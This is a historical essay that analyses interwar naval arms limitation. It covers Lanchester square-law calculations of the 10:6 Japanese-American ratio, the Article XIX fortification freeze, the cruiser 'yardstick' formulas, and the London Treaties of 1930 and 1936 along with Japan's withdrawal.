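- At 10 against 6, the squares are 100 and 36. The difference is 64, so the larger fleet wins with eight ships left.

Japan loses both battles, and its extra ship increases American losses by less than one ship. If the fleets met at full strength, the gap between 60 and 70 percent would be far too small to decide the war. To win by quality alone, a 70 percent fleet would need ships about twice as effective as the American ones (100/49), and a 60 percent fleet would need them to be 2.8 times as effective (100/36). The Japanese doctrine makes sense only if the American fleet arrives much weaker than when it set out.

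### What the Pacific crossing could cost

The Japanese rule has such a loss built into it. A planner who says an attacker needs 15 ships to match 10 is in effect assuming that a third of the attacking fleet will be missing or useless when the battle starts. American officers made this assumption explicit. Zimm's *American Calculations of Battleline Strength, 1941-2* describes their rule that a fleet loses 10 percent of its effectiveness for every 1,000 nautical miles from its main base, because hulls foul, machinery wears out, morale falls and the enemy attacks along the way. By this rule, 10 ships operating 3,000 nautical miles from base are only as effective as 7.

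The table applies the square law to an American fleet that starts with ten ships and loses some before the battle, whether to submarines, breakdowns or duty in another ocean.

| American ships missing | Against 7 Japanese ships | Against 6 Japanese ships |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | U.S. wins, 7.1 left | U.S. wins, 8.0 left |
| 1 | U.S. wins, 5.7 left | U.S. wins, 6.7 left |
| 2 | U.S. wins, 3.9 left | U.S. wins, 5.3 left |
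| 3 | even | U.S. wins, 3.6 left |
| 4 | Japan wins, 3.6 left | even |
| 5 | Japan wins, 4.9 left | Japan wins, 3.3 left |

With three ships missing, the battle is even if Japan has 70 percent of American strength, and the Americans win if it has 60 percent. By the American rule of thumb, the disputed ten points are equivalent to about 1,000 miles of ocean.

Dividing the American fleet has a similar effect. Suppose it arrives in two groups of five and Japan can fight them one after the other. Seven Japanese ships would destroy the first group and have 4.9 left, almost enough to match the second. With six ships, Japan would have only 3.3 left after the first fight, and the second group would beat them easily. In the early 1920s the United States kept its 12 strongest battleships in the Pacific and six older ones in the Atlantic, according to Braisted. It planned to bring them together before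 advancing.

All this depends on whether a loss of "effectiveness" means losing ships or shooting less well. If the crossing sinks or disables 30 percent of the ships, the fleet loses about half its fighting strength, because strength depends on the square of the number of ships, and 7² is 49 while 10² is 100. If all ten ships arrive but shoot only 70 percent as well, the fleet keeps 70 percent of its strength and should beat seven Japanese ships comfortably. For worse shooting alone to make the two sides equal, the crossing would have to cut American firepower by 51 percent against a 70 percent fleet and by 64 percent against a 60 percent fleet. Zimm notes that the American rule was never precise about how to apply the loss.

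The rule was also vague about distance. Three thousand miles is roughly the distance from Hawaii to Guam. Braisted gives 7,000 miles for the whole crossing to the Philippines, and over that distance the rule, taken literally, would leave the Americans with 3 ships out of 10. The result depended heavily on where the fleet could find a working base.

Japan could not count on inflicting the necessary losses either. Its navy called the plan "ambush and decrease" and, according to Zimm, tried it in many war games. In these games, the Japanese side never located the American fleet and worked out its route in time to concentrate the submarines and light forces the plan relied on. Zimm, drawing on David Evans and Mark Peattie's history of the Japanese navy, *Kaigun* (1997), adds that Japan hoped to close the gap with harder training and better ships. If the Americans had already lost three ships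 in ten, a 60 percent fleet would need ships only about 1.4 times as good. That was a more realistic target than 2.8, but it assumed that the ambush had largely worked.

### Article XIX and the trade of bases for tonnage

Japan could also make the crossing harder by limiting American bases. Kato Tomosaburo accepted the lower ratio in exchange for a halt to fortification, which became Article XIX of the 1922 treaty. According to Asada, Kato thought American bases in the Philippines and Guam mattered more than haggling over ratios.

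The text in Foreign Relations of the United States required fortifications and naval bases in listed territories to stay as they were at signing. The three countries could not build new ones there, enlarge existing repair yards or strengthen coastal defenses, but they could replace worn-out weapons and equipment.

| | Covered by the freeze | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Its Pacific islands, including the Philippines, Guam and the Aleutians | Hawaii, and islands near the American mainland, Alaska and the Panama Canal Zone |
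| British Empire | Hong Kong and British Pacific islands east of 110° east | Islands near Canada; Australia and its territories; New Zealand |
| Japan | The Kuriles, Bonins, Amami-Oshima, Ryukyus, Taiwan and Pescadores, and any Pacific islands it acquired later | The Japanese home islands |

The 110° line left Britain free to build a large base at Singapore, which lies a little west of it. Japan kept its home ports, which were close to the expected battle, while the nearest territory the United States could still fortify was Hawaii.

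By the Japanese rule, an attacker needs 1.5 times the defender's strength, which assumes that the American fleet arrives with a third of its strength gone. For 60 percent to be adequate, the attacker must need 1.67 times, which means the American fleet must lose two-fifths. By the American rule of thumb, fewer than 700 extra miles would cause that additional loss. The lack of a dockyard for damaged ships could plausibly weaken the fleet as much. The clause could therefore make 60 percent sufficient for Japan in its own waters, though it left Japan just as weak anywhere else.

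Captain F. H. Schofield of the U.S. Navy thought the effect was much larger. In *Some Effects of the Washington Conference on American Naval Strategy* (1923), a confidential lecture at the Army War College, he said the navy would have no real base nearer the Philippines than San Francisco. Pearl Harbor had docks and workshops but no large protected harbor. He expected the fleet and its supply ships to number at least 600 and to cover 1,200 square miles when cruising. If Japan seized Manila Bay first, all those ships would have to fight their way into some other harbor, and the American lead in battleships might be lost in the attempt. He said Japan's best strategy would be to make the Americans use their few ships to fight its large army.

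Schofield was asking the army for help, so he had reason to stress the danger. The freeze also left ways around it. Schofield himself pointed out that the treaty allowed any number of submarines and aircraft in the Philippines, and Braisted describes a secret American project for a mobile base, with floating dry docks that the fleet could take along.

Hughes had doubted, with good reason, that Congress would pay for the forbidden bases anyway. The navy had never obtained enough money for a main base in the western Pacific, and in 1920, before the treaty, its planners already expected Guam and the Philippines to fall long before the fleet arrived. In 1936, in a meeting recorded by the U.S. State Department, officials discussed a British proposal to renew Article XIX. Admiral William Standley said the country was certainly not going to fortify Manila, and General Stanley Embick said the army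 considered the Philippines indefensible. Article XIX still had value for Japan, because its planners no longer had to prepare for the possibility that Congress would change its mind.

### How well the model describes real fighting

The square law assumes that ships are identical. American officers knew they were not, and the Naval War College built detailed tables of guns, armor and accuracy for its war games. Zimm used the college's figures from the 1930s to compare the 15 American and ten Japanese battleships of the treaty fleets. In total guns and in the number of hits the ships could absorb, the ratio was still very close to 10:6. If the ships were identical, the square law at that ratio would predict that the Japanese line lost a percentage of its strength 2.8 times as fast as the American line. Zimm's figure was about four times at medium range, where American armor worked best, and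 about twice at long range, which suited the thicker decks of the Japanese ships. The Japanese line was also faster, so its commander could probably choose the range.

At four to one, Zimm expects American losses to be a sixteenth of Japan's. This seems to be a mistake, because he squares a ratio that already includes the square law. Solved from his starting point, the equations give American losses of about 13 percent of the line by the time all of Japan's is destroyed. Even that assumes a fight to the last ship, but most battleships carried about 100 rounds per gun, enough for roughly two hours' fire at long range, and no sensible commander would use them all.

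History gives only limited support to the idea that the larger fleet wins. The U.S. Naval Institute (1937) published a count of 99 naval battles in which the attacker won 80. In the 78 battles with reliable figures for both sides, the smaller force won 43. The count suggests that a difference of ten points in tonnage was a weak guide to who would win. It is still consistent with the square law, because a weaker fleet usually avoids battle unless it has some other advantage, such as surprise or better crews. It is also consistent with the Japanese rule, because a fleet defending its home waters can be the attacker in a given battle, as the Japanese were at Tsushima.

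Japan began the war in December 1941 by crossing the Pacific itself. Its carrier planes attacked Pearl Harbor, where eight of the 17 American battleships lay, sinking five and damaging the other three. In one morning, the raid did the damage that "ambush and decrease" had never managed in a war game. Zimm recalculated the balance for April 1942, after two new American battleships had joined the fleet, and found that the American line still had a clear lead at its preferred ranges. The lead shrank when he subtracted 30 percent for distance, and disappeared at many ranges when he also removed three old ships unfit for the line.

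The two battle lines never met in the daylight gun duel that both navies had planned. The older American battleships were too slow to keep up with the carriers, and the fleet was short of oil tankers and escorts. The US Navy had also given up the idea of a single rush to the Philippines after its war games showed that a direct advance could end in disaster. From 1934 it planned to cross the Pacific in stages and set up bases on the way. Each new base shortened the distance over which the fleet lost strength, and much of the Japanese calculation depended on that distance.

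Aircraft violated a more basic assumption of Lanchester's equations, that both sides fire continuously and wear each other down together. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* explains that carriers attack in pulses, so the side that strikes effectively first gains a large advantage. Suppose three carriers face four, and each carrier's planes can knock out one enemy carrier. If the three strike first, they knock out three of the four, then lose one to the survivor's reply and have two left. Under the square law, the four should have won with 2.6 left.

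At Midway in June 1942, the Americans, with three carriers and the help of planes based on the island, sank four Japanese carriers and lost one of their own. The Japanese had grouped their carriers together, as the square law suggests doing with battleships. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Carrier Versus Carrier (Us Versus Them)* judges that this grouping contributed significantly to their defeat. Massed carriers can launch a stronger strike and share their fighter cover, but a single sighting gives the enemy the position of all of them.

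The largest omission was time, since a model of one battle does not account for shipbuilding. On December 1, 1941, by Zimm's figures, the United States had 82 surface warships under construction and Japan had 21, a ratio of about 10 to 2.6. Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018) puts Japan's economic output at 18 percent of America's, so a treaty share of 60 percent was far more than Japan could have maintained in an unrestricted race.

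### Why neither side felt safe at 60 percent

If an attacker really needs a 50 percent margin, two countries can both be safe at home without equal fleets. If the American fleet has a strength of 10, Japan is safe in its own waters with 6.7 or more, and the United States is safe in its own waters as long as Japan has no more than 15. Ratios of 10:7 and 10:10 both meet these conditions.

The Philippines made the problem much harder because they lay on Japan's side of the ocean, and the United States could protect them only with a fleet able to win there. That required more than 1.5 times Japan's strength, but Japan's planners thought the same margin would leave their own country exposed, so no single ratio could give both navies what they wanted.

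Officers in both navies were unhappy with 10:6. Many Japanese officers believed they would lose. American officers expected to arrive with 7 against 6, a 17 percent lead that they considered barely adequate. Before the conference, the navy's General Board had asked for a fleet twice the size of Japan's. Kato Kanji also argued that peacetime numbers understated the American advantage, because a rich industrial country could build many more ships after war broke out, while Japan would have to win early with the ships it already had. By that reasoning, even 10:10 would have favored the United States.

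Article XIX of the Washington Naval Treaty eased the conflict by freezing fortifications and naval bases in parts of the Pacific rather than changing the number of ships. The limits on American bases made it harder for the United States both to attack Japan and to save the Philippines.

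## How the naval powers tried to compare unlike ships

The Washington treaty limited each new cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could build. Cruisers were fast, lightly armored ships that scouted for the battle fleet, raided enemy merchant shipping and protected their own country's. For the rest of the 1920s, the powers built cruisers and then tried to agree on how to count them.

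### The cruiser race

Britain already had a few cruisers close to the new 10,000-ton limit. The Hawkins class displaced about 9,800 tons, carried seven 7.5-inch guns and had a designed speed of 30 knots, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1939), which treats the class as a forecast of later cruisers. The next British ships were about the same size but had eight 8-inch guns, and critics nicknamed them "tin-clads." Navies had good reason to build up to the limit, because a smaller cruiser would probably lose to one that used the full allowance. But fitting heavy guns and high speed into 10,000 tons left little weight for armor. Captain A. H. Van Keuren, an American naval constructor, called the result "an artificial type" that violated every principle of good design (quoted in Braisted, 1991, *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*).

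Japan had laid down six of these heavy cruisers and Britain five before the US Congress authorized any, according to a thesis published by the Naval History and Heritage Command. Congress approved eight in 1924, but the navy had started only two by 1927. By early 1929, Japan had completed eight and laid down four more, and Britain had completed nine and laid down four. That February, Congress authorized another 15, which brought the American program to 23. Together the three countries had built, begun or approved at least 48 large cruisers in seven years.

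Demand for big cruisers predated the treaty, as the Hawkins class shows. But with battleship building almost at a halt, a navy that wanted more strength had to build other types of ship. Pen & Sword's *Warships After London* says that France and Japan in particular used cruisers and submarines to make up for having fewer capital ships.

Merchant ships that could be armed in a war were also not counted. The treaty, as printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, allowed governments to strengthen the decks of merchant ships in peacetime so that they could carry 6-inch guns in a war. According to Braisted, American officers complained that Britain had five times as many large merchant ships suitable for conversion into cruisers.

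### Why the Geneva conference failed

In 1927 President Calvin Coolidge invited the other treaty powers to Geneva to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy refused to negotiate, leaving the United States, Britain and Japan to hold talks from June 20 to August 4. British naval leaders had already assured Rear Admiral Hilary Jones, the US Navy's main expert on arms limitation, that they accepted parity with the United States, but the British and American delegations then proposed to equalize different things.

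The Americans wanted to limit each navy's total cruiser tonnage and let it choose its own mix of ships. They suggested 250,000 to 300,000 tons each for themselves and Britain, and 150,000 to 180,000 for Japan. The British wanted to split cruisers into a heavy class of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns and a light class of 6,000 tons with 6-inch guns, and to fix the number in each. They said they needed at least 70 cruisers, 15 heavy and 55 light.

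Seventy such ships come to 480,000 tons. Under a 300,000-ton limit, Britain could have built its 15 heavy cruisers and only 25 light ones. Admiral John Jellicoe argued that even 70 was modest. He told reporters that Britain had 114 cruisers in 1914, yet a dozen German warships outside the North Sea still sank more than 220,000 tons of merchant shipping. A cruiser can guard only one stretch of ocean at a time, so Britain cared more about the number of ships than about the power of each.

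The United States had few bases across the Pacific, so it wanted large ships that could travel far, survive damage and operate alone. To match Britain under the British plan, it would have had to build dozens of small cruisers that its admirals did not want. The American plan would have let it put most of its tonnage into heavy cruisers, which would have outgunned most of the ships protecting British trade.

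The Americans eventually offered a limit of 400,000 tons, the most their General Board would accept, and Jones still hoped to build 25 heavy cruisers within it. Japan wanted a total well below the British figure, according to Time's *Limitations Deadlock*, so raising the limit to satisfy Britain made agreement with Japan harder.

The delegates also learned that they had been measuring battleships differently. Britain had reported its capital ships in "legend" tons, an older measure. In the standard tons of the 1922 treaty, they came to about 604,000, so the real ratio of the three battle fleets was closer to 6:5:3 than to 5:5:3.

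Bad temper made agreement harder. Jones had threatened the Japanese before the conference with an arms race backed by America's "unlimited wealth," according to the U.S. Naval Institute, and neither Coolidge nor the British prime minister tried to rescue the talks. But a friendlier mood would not have closed a gap of at least 80,000 tons. According to the thesis from the Naval History and Heritage Command, Britain did not really concede parity until 1929. That seems fair, because a country concedes little by accepting equality at a level higher than the other side wants to build.

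In July 1928, Britain and France proposed limits that would have made the problem worse. Their plan covered cruisers with guns larger than 6 inches and submarines of more than 600 tons, but left out Britain's light cruisers and France's small coastal submarines, the ships each most wanted. The General Board replied that leaving out 6-inch cruisers "constitutes, in effect, no limitation," and that a small submarine could carry as destructive a torpedo as a large one.

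### The yardstick formula

In February 1929, Jones suggested to the State Department that a formula might express the value of a light cruiser in terms of a heavy one. Hugh Gibson, who had led the American delegation at Geneva, made the idea public in April. In his speech, archived by The American Presidency Project, he proposed calculating "equivalent tonnage" from a ship's age, displacement and gun caliber. Newspapers called the formula the yardstick. It was meant to measure different ships on one scale, much as analysts now express different AI chips as multiples of one Nvidia model.

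The U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes)*, a telegram of July 1929, set out the principles for comparing cruisers. Negotiators would take a new 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns as the standard and discount other cruisers for age and lighter guns. Secretary of State Henry Stimson left out speed and armor, reasoning that they depended on the other factors.

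Jones and the General Board each supplied a formula. Jones's was

E = D × A × G

where E is fighting value, D is displacement in tons, A is a factor for age and G is a factor for guns. A new ship had an age factor of 1.00 and lost 0.02 a year, so it was worth 60 percent of its original value at 20, the age for scrapping. The gun factor was 1.00 for 8-inch guns and 0.96 for 6-inch guns. Jones set the two so close together because the 6-inch gun fired faster and was just as effective at normal battle ranges. Admiral William Pratt, who later advised the American delegation in London, put the rates at nine shots a minute against three.

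The Board preferred to leave guns out. Its formula was E = D × A, with the age factor for a ship n years old given by

A = 1 − (n − 2)(n + 7)/K

The Board supplied a table of values for the constant K. Braisted reports that the Board valued a 20-year-old cruiser at half its original worth, which implies a K of 972 (18 × 27 ÷ 0.5). Under the Board's method, a ship lost value slowly at first and faster later, while Jones's formula subtracted the same amount every year.

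The table applies both formulas to a new heavy cruiser, a new light cruiser of the 7,000-ton size the Americans were considering, and one of their existing Omaha-class ships. The Omahas had 6-inch guns, and the Board listed them at 7,500 tons each.

| Ship | Jones's formula | General Board's formula |
|---|---|---|
| New heavy cruiser, 10,000 tons | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| New light cruiser, 7,000 tons | 6,720 | 7,000 |
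| Omaha class at 12 years old | 5,472 | 6,034 |
| Omaha class at 20 years old | 4,320 | 3,750 |

In the third line, for example, Jones's age factor after 12 years is 1 − 0.24, or 0.76, and 7,500 × 0.76 × 0.96 is 5,472. The two formulas' results differ by about 10 percent for the 12-year-old ship, and the formula that gives the higher result at 12 years gives the lower one at 20.

The gun factor could matter much more. Late in the talks, the United States and Britain were arguing over whether the Americans should have three more heavy cruisers or substitute four or five light ones. By Jones's formula, three heavy cruisers are worth 30,000 points, or about 4.5 new light ones. If the gun factor were the ratio of the calibers, 6/8 or 0.75, the same three ships would be worth 5.7 light ones. The formula itself provided no way to tell which factor was right.

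### Why the yardstick lapsed

The General Board called comparisons between different classes of warship "unsound in principle" because a navy's strength depended on what its ships had to do as well as on their combined fighting value. It thought that age was easy enough to measure but the weights used in the comparisons were subjective, and that adding more factors would only produce more disagreement.

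President Herbert Hoover pressed ahead and, on September 11, 1929, called the Board to the White House to discuss Britain's latest proposal, a fleet of 50 cruisers totaling 339,000 tons. He had the Board's secretary, Captain R. L. Ghormley, work out the American equivalent using age and displacement. Ghormley arrived at 21 heavy cruisers, the ten Omahas and five new light cruisers. When he added the gun factor, the number of new light cruisers fell to 4.5, presumably because Britain had more 6-inch ships to discount.

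Hoover asked whether 21, 10 and 4 were the correct results of the formula, and the officers said yes. That afternoon they learned that Stimson had drafted a telegram saying the Board accepted those numbers as parity. The officers objected that they had only confirmed the arithmetic. By late evening they had agreed to a version with five new light cruisers. The result gave the United States about 315,000 tons against Britain's 339,000, because the formula gave extra credit for newer ships.

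The two governments never agreed on the weights. In a July message preserved by the U.S. State Department, the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, said that little could be done until the yardstick arrived. But Braisted writes that the Americans withheld the values in their formulas from the British throughout the summer.

In the meantime, ordinary bargaining had done more to close the gap than any formula. Britain lowered its demand from 70 cruisers to 60 in July and 50 in August, and let the Americans have more heavy cruisers than it had itself. By September, according to a U.S. State Department telegram, the experts disagreed only about the guns or type of three American cruisers. The Hawera Star's *Naval Parity* (1929) reports that Charles Dawes, the American ambassador in London, described the remaining difference as 30,000 tons out of 2.4 million.

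A formula for comparing the British and American fleets could not settle how many ships Japan would ask for. MacDonald would not accept more than 18 American heavy cruisers because of Japan. If the United States had 23, he argued, Japan could claim 16, one more than Britain's 15. With 18, Japan's claim would fall to 13, and Japan might settle for 12. He based this on the 5:5:3 ratio, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's thesis, but the figures fit the 70 percent that Japan was demanding.

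The United States accepted 18 heavy cruisers at the London conference in February 1930. By then Stimson spoke of the "futility" of the yardstick for comparing ships, and Jones replied that it was meant only for particular building programs at a particular time. The Spectator's *The Formula of Parity* (1929) had already called this kind of parity a fiction, though a harmless one if countries kept their recent promise to renounce war.

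### The London Treaty of 1930

The treaty that the delegates signed on April 22, 1930 dealt with unlike ships by giving each type its own limit. Its text, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, separates heavy from light cruisers at a gun caliber of 6.1 inches. A destroyer could displace up to 1,850 tons and carry guns of up to 5.1 inches. The limits, in tons, applied to ships completed by the end of 1936:

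| | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60.2% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70.0% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70.3% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.75% |

The treaty also capped the number of heavy cruisers at 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. Japan could have two-thirds as many as the United States but only 60 percent of the tonnage, because its ships were smaller on average.

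Japan's overall share was 1,290 tons short of 70 percent, less than the weight of one large destroyer. Excluding submarines, in which Japan had equality, its share was 66.4 percent. A Japanese admiral who cared most about heavy cruisers could still say that the treaty gave him 60 percent, and the quarrel over the treaty became a political crisis in Tokyo.

The American delegate David Reed and the Japanese ambassador Matsudaira Tsuneo softened the heavy-cruiser figure by delaying the last three American ships. The United States could complete 15 heavy cruisers by 1935, but it could not finish the sixteenth before 1936, the seventeenth before 1937 or the eighteenth before 1938.

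| Year | Most heavy cruisers the United States could have completed | Their tonnage | Japan's share by tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | 15 | 150,000 | 72.3% |
| 1936 | 16 | 160,000 | 67.8% |
| 1937 | 17 | 170,000 | 63.8% |
| 1938 | 18 | 180,000 | 60.2% |

The treaty expired at the end of 1936, and the parties had to meet in 1935 to negotiate a new one. Japan would enter those talks with more than 70 percent of American heavy-cruiser tonnage, while the United States could point to a signed limit of 60 percent. Charles Adams, the US secretary of the navy, told senators that the delay in building the last American heavy cruisers was a compromise with Japan's demand for 10:7, according to the U.S. Senate's *London Naval Treaty of 1930* (1930). He added that the navy could improve those ships by learning from the earlier ones. Pratt thought the delay did little harm, Braisted writes, because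 Congress was unlikely to pay for a full 5:3 lead by 1936.

Japan had already completed or begun the 12 heavy cruisers the treaty allowed it, so it could add no more until one became old enough to replace. The United States had only just begun to commission its own. In Braisted's view, the treaty helped the American navy most by making Japan stop or sharply cut its building while the Americans caught up.

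The treaty also scrapped nine older battleships (five British, three American and one Japanese) and postponed nearly all replacements until after 1936. Britain and the United States would each have 15 battleships, and Japan 9, well before the 1942 date in the Washington schedule.

### What counted as parity between Britain and the United States

The London Treaty set an exchange rate between heavy and light cruisers, even though the yardstick was gone. The United States could build 15,166 tons of light cruisers in place of each of its last three heavy cruisers. If it gave up all three, it would have 150,000 tons of heavy cruisers and about 189,000 tons of light ones, matching the British total of 339,000. The 15,166 figure seems to be the tonnage the United States would then need to match Britain, divided by three.

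At that exchange rate, a ton of light cruiser was worth about 66 percent of a ton of heavy cruiser, while Jones's gun factor had put it at 96 percent. Jones still wanted heavy cruisers because he valued their range and ability to survive damage, which the formula did not measure.

Either choice left American admirals dissatisfied. If the United States built all 18 heavy cruisers, its cruisers would total 323,500 tons, which Admiral Charles Hughes, the chief of naval operations, told the Senate was not parity in tonnage. If it stopped at 15, it would match Britain's tonnage, but Rear Admiral Henry Hough objected that it would have ships unsuited to its needs. Pratt replied that equal tonnage would make fighting strength as equal as anyone could arrange.

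The Senate's summary of the hearings lists ten admirals who thought parity should take account of overseas bases, merchant shipping and the job of protecting trade, as well as fighting ships. Adams answered that once negotiators counted those, they would also have to count fuel, food, population and wealth, and would never reach an agreement. His argument is hard to fault as a guide to negotiating, but the admirals were probably right that equal fleets would not make the two countries equally strong at sea.

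The London Treaty counted aircraft carriers of any size, whereas the 1922 definition had covered only those of more than 10,000 tons. But it did not limit surface warships of 600 tons or less, whatever weapons they carried. It also defined a light cruiser by its guns alone, so a navy could build one as large as a heavy cruiser. Pratt considered this an advantage for the United States, which had never agreed to the smaller ships Britain preferred.

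France and Italy did not accept the new tonnage limits. To protect the three countries that did, the treaty let any of them exceed its own limits if an outside power's shipbuilding threatened its security. The other two could then make a proportionate increase in the same category. American officials disagreed about whether they could answer an increase in British light cruisers with heavy ones, and never settled the question.

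## Why the naval treaties broke down in the 1930s

The London Treaty of 1930 was the last agreement to fix ratios among the American, British and Japanese navies. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the 1922 treaty, and in January 1936 it withdrew from the next conference. By the end of that year no limit remained on the total size of any of the three fleets. The limits ended legally, because Japan used the withdrawal procedure in the 1922 treaty and the London quotas expired on schedule.

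### The dispute in Tokyo over the 1930 treaty

In November 1929 the cabinet of Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi set three aims for the London conference. According to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*, Japan wanted 70 percent of American tonnage in auxiliary warships overall, 70 percent in heavy cruisers, and 78,000 tons of submarines, the amount it already had. It got 69.75 percent, 60 percent and 52,700 tons. The overall ratio was close enough, but the heavy cruiser ratio was ten points short, and the submarine limit required Japan to give up about a third of its submarine tonnage.

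Kato Kanji, the admiral who had fought for 70 percent in Washington, was now chief of the Naval General Staff, which drew up the war plans. Kato argued that Japan had already surrendered parity, that 70 percent was "the minimum compatible with national security," and that the Americans should make the next concession, according to an American telegram kept by the U.S. Department of State. Hamaguchi believed that failure in London would start an arms race Japan could not win. While they argued, Henry Stimson, the American secretary of state, hinted that the United States and Britain might sign without Japan. Hamaguchi went to the emperor, who told him to make every effort to conclude a treaty. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Kato gave way, and members of the Japanese delegation in London came to blows.

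The quarrel resumed over ratification. Under Japan's constitution the emperor commanded the armed forces, and opponents argued that the cabinet had usurped his authority by overruling the General Staff. The National Diet Library's *Diagram of the various factions* puts the navy minister and his deputy on one side, and Kato, Kato's deputy Suetsugu Nobumasa and Togo Heihachiro, the victor of Tsushima, on the other. The opposition party in parliament joined the attack. The navy also asked for 500 million yen of new spending as compensation, which seriously threatened the government's plan to economize, and refused to go below 378 million. The two sides eventually compromised.

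Hamaguchi won the Privy Council's approval, and six weeks later a gunman shot him. He died the following year. Kato had lost the vote, but over the next few years he and his allies drove the treaty's supporters out of the navy's important posts. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) uses the navy's own records to trace this split in the navy to the 1920s, when officers on the General Staff increasingly opposed the Navy Ministry's policy of arms limitation.

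### Manchuria

In September 1931 the Japanese army began to seize Manchuria, in northeastern China, without the cabinet's permission. The conquest broke the Nine-Power Treaty, an agreement on China that the naval treaty's signatories had also signed in Washington on the same day, though it broke no naval limit. 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021) explains that the eight foreign powers in the agreement promised China not to expand their existing privileges there or seek new exclusive rights. Japan left the League of Nations in 1933, after the League refused to recognize the conquest.

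The army's success also changed what naval officers could hope for at home. In December 1934 the American ambassador, Joseph Grew, reported his Dutch colleague's view that the navy wanted to emulate the army to avoid losing standing with the public (*The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*). *Return to great power competition*, a study of the navy's publicity, finds that the navy lost control of the public debate after the London conference and the Manchurian crisis, and began trying to regain it in mid-1933.

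### The demand for a common upper limit

The London Treaty required a new conference in 1935, and the three governments held preliminary talks in London from October to December 1934. Rear Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku represented Japan. Papers Past's *Naval Parleys* reports that he told reporters he had brought a plan to replace the ratios with a total tonnage based on equal rights for every country, regardless of its coastline or the length of its sea routes. The Japanese called this equal ceiling the common upper limit.

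The effect depended on the level, which Japan left open but said should be low. Applied to the capital ship ceilings of 1922, it would have worked like this:

| Common limit on capital ships | United States and Britain, each | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| 525,000 tons | no change | may add 210,000 tons |
| 315,000 tons | give up 210,000 tons (40%) | no change |
| 157,500 tons | give up 367,500 tons (70%) | gives up 157,500 tons (50%) |

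The last line corresponds to an offer by Saito Hiroshi, Japan's ambassador in Washington. Papers Past's *Japan to Act* reports that he said Japan would discard half its navy in return for a common limit. The other two navies would have had to discard 70 percent of theirs to reach that limit, so the offer was less generous than it sounded.

Japan also wanted to abolish or sharply reduce the ships it considered offensive. In remarks printed in Time, Admiral Nagano Osami, who led Japan's delegation at the later conference, called aircraft carriers the most offensive naval weapons because their planes could strike far inland. An American fleet crossing the Pacific would depend on carriers much more than a Japanese fleet waiting near its own airfields.

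Norman Davis gave the fullest American answer in January 1936, in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*. "Equal armaments do not insure equal security," he told the conference. He argued that a country's ability to defend itself also depended on its army, air force and fortifications, its distance from other powers, its coastline and the location of its possessions, so navies had to be unequal. He saw no way to separate offensive ships from defensive ones, because the difference lay in how a navy used them. He instead proposed a proportional cut in all the fleets, which would have kept the existing ratios.

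The United States and Japan had reversed their positions since 1921, when Charles Evans Hughes refused to discuss national needs and Japan based its case on geography. The United States now relied on geography, while Japan wanted the same limit for every country.

Davis defined equal security as superiority of defense in each country's own waters. Equal fleets meet that test fairly well, since both navies thought an attacker crossing the ocean needed a 50 percent margin. But with equal fleets the United States would have lost any prospect of winning near Japan, and with it the hope of relieving the Philippines and much of its influence over what Japan did in China. Unlike Japan, the United States and Britain also had other oceans to guard. These were serious objections, but they concerned the defense of distant possessions and interests more than the safety of American shores.

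### Notice and walkout

Japan asked the other powers to join it in giving notice of withdrawal from the Washington Naval Treaty, but none agreed. On December 19, 1934, Japan's Privy Council approved withdrawal, and delighted naval authorities radioed the news to their squadrons and bases, according to Papers Past's *To Be Renounced*. Ambassador Saito delivered the notice ten days later. He said in an accompanying statement that Japan's basic policy was to end the ratio system and that Japan had no intention of enlarging its navy aggressively, according to *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*. Because one party's notice ended the treaty for all five, it would lapse after December 31, 1936.

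The conference opened in London on December 9, 1935. By early January the Japanese government was divided about how long to stay. According to a Tokyo newspaper cited in the Ashburton Guardian's *Japan Remaining* (1936), the Foreign Office wanted to keep arguing for the common upper limit and win over world opinion, while naval spokesmen wanted an early break. Japan withdrew on January 15, as the navy had wanted. Papers Past's *Japan Withdraws* describes the other delegations as somewhat relieved.

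### The London Treaty of 1936

The United States, Britain and France stayed and signed a treaty on March 25, 1936. Italy did not sign at the time. Davis (1936), in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, told the Senate that every naval power at the conference except Britain and the United States had refused to continue the ratios. The new treaty therefore limited the size of each ship and left each country free to build as many as it liked. The text, in the New Zealand General Assembly's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1936), set these limits:

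| Type | Largest displacement | Largest gun | Other restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ship | 35,000 tons | 14 inches | none under 17,500 tons until 1943 |
| Aircraft carrier | 23,000 tons | 6.1 inches | |
| Heavy cruiser | | | none until 1943 |
| Light cruiser | 8,000 tons | 6.1 inches | |
| Submarine | 2,000 tons | 5.1 inches | |

The treaty left a gap of 9,500 tons between the largest cruiser and the smallest ordinary battleship, which was meant to stop navies from inventing a new class of ship in between. Each government also had to announce its building program every year and send the others a description of each ship, including its size, speed and guns, at least four months before laying the keel. This was more notice than either earlier treaty had required, and it helped the signatories avoid surprises even though there were no fleet totals to enforce.

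Several escalator clauses allowed a party to exceed the limits if somebody else did:

- If any of the five Washington powers had not accepted the 14-inch gun by April 1, 1937, the maximum would return to 16 inches.
- If another country's cruiser building endangered a party's security, the party could build cruisers of up to 10,000 tons, heavy ones included, and so could the other signatories.
- If a country outside the treaty built or authorized an oversized battleship, carrier or submarine, a party could announce how far it meant to depart from the limits. The signatories would consult, and after three months each could go ahead.
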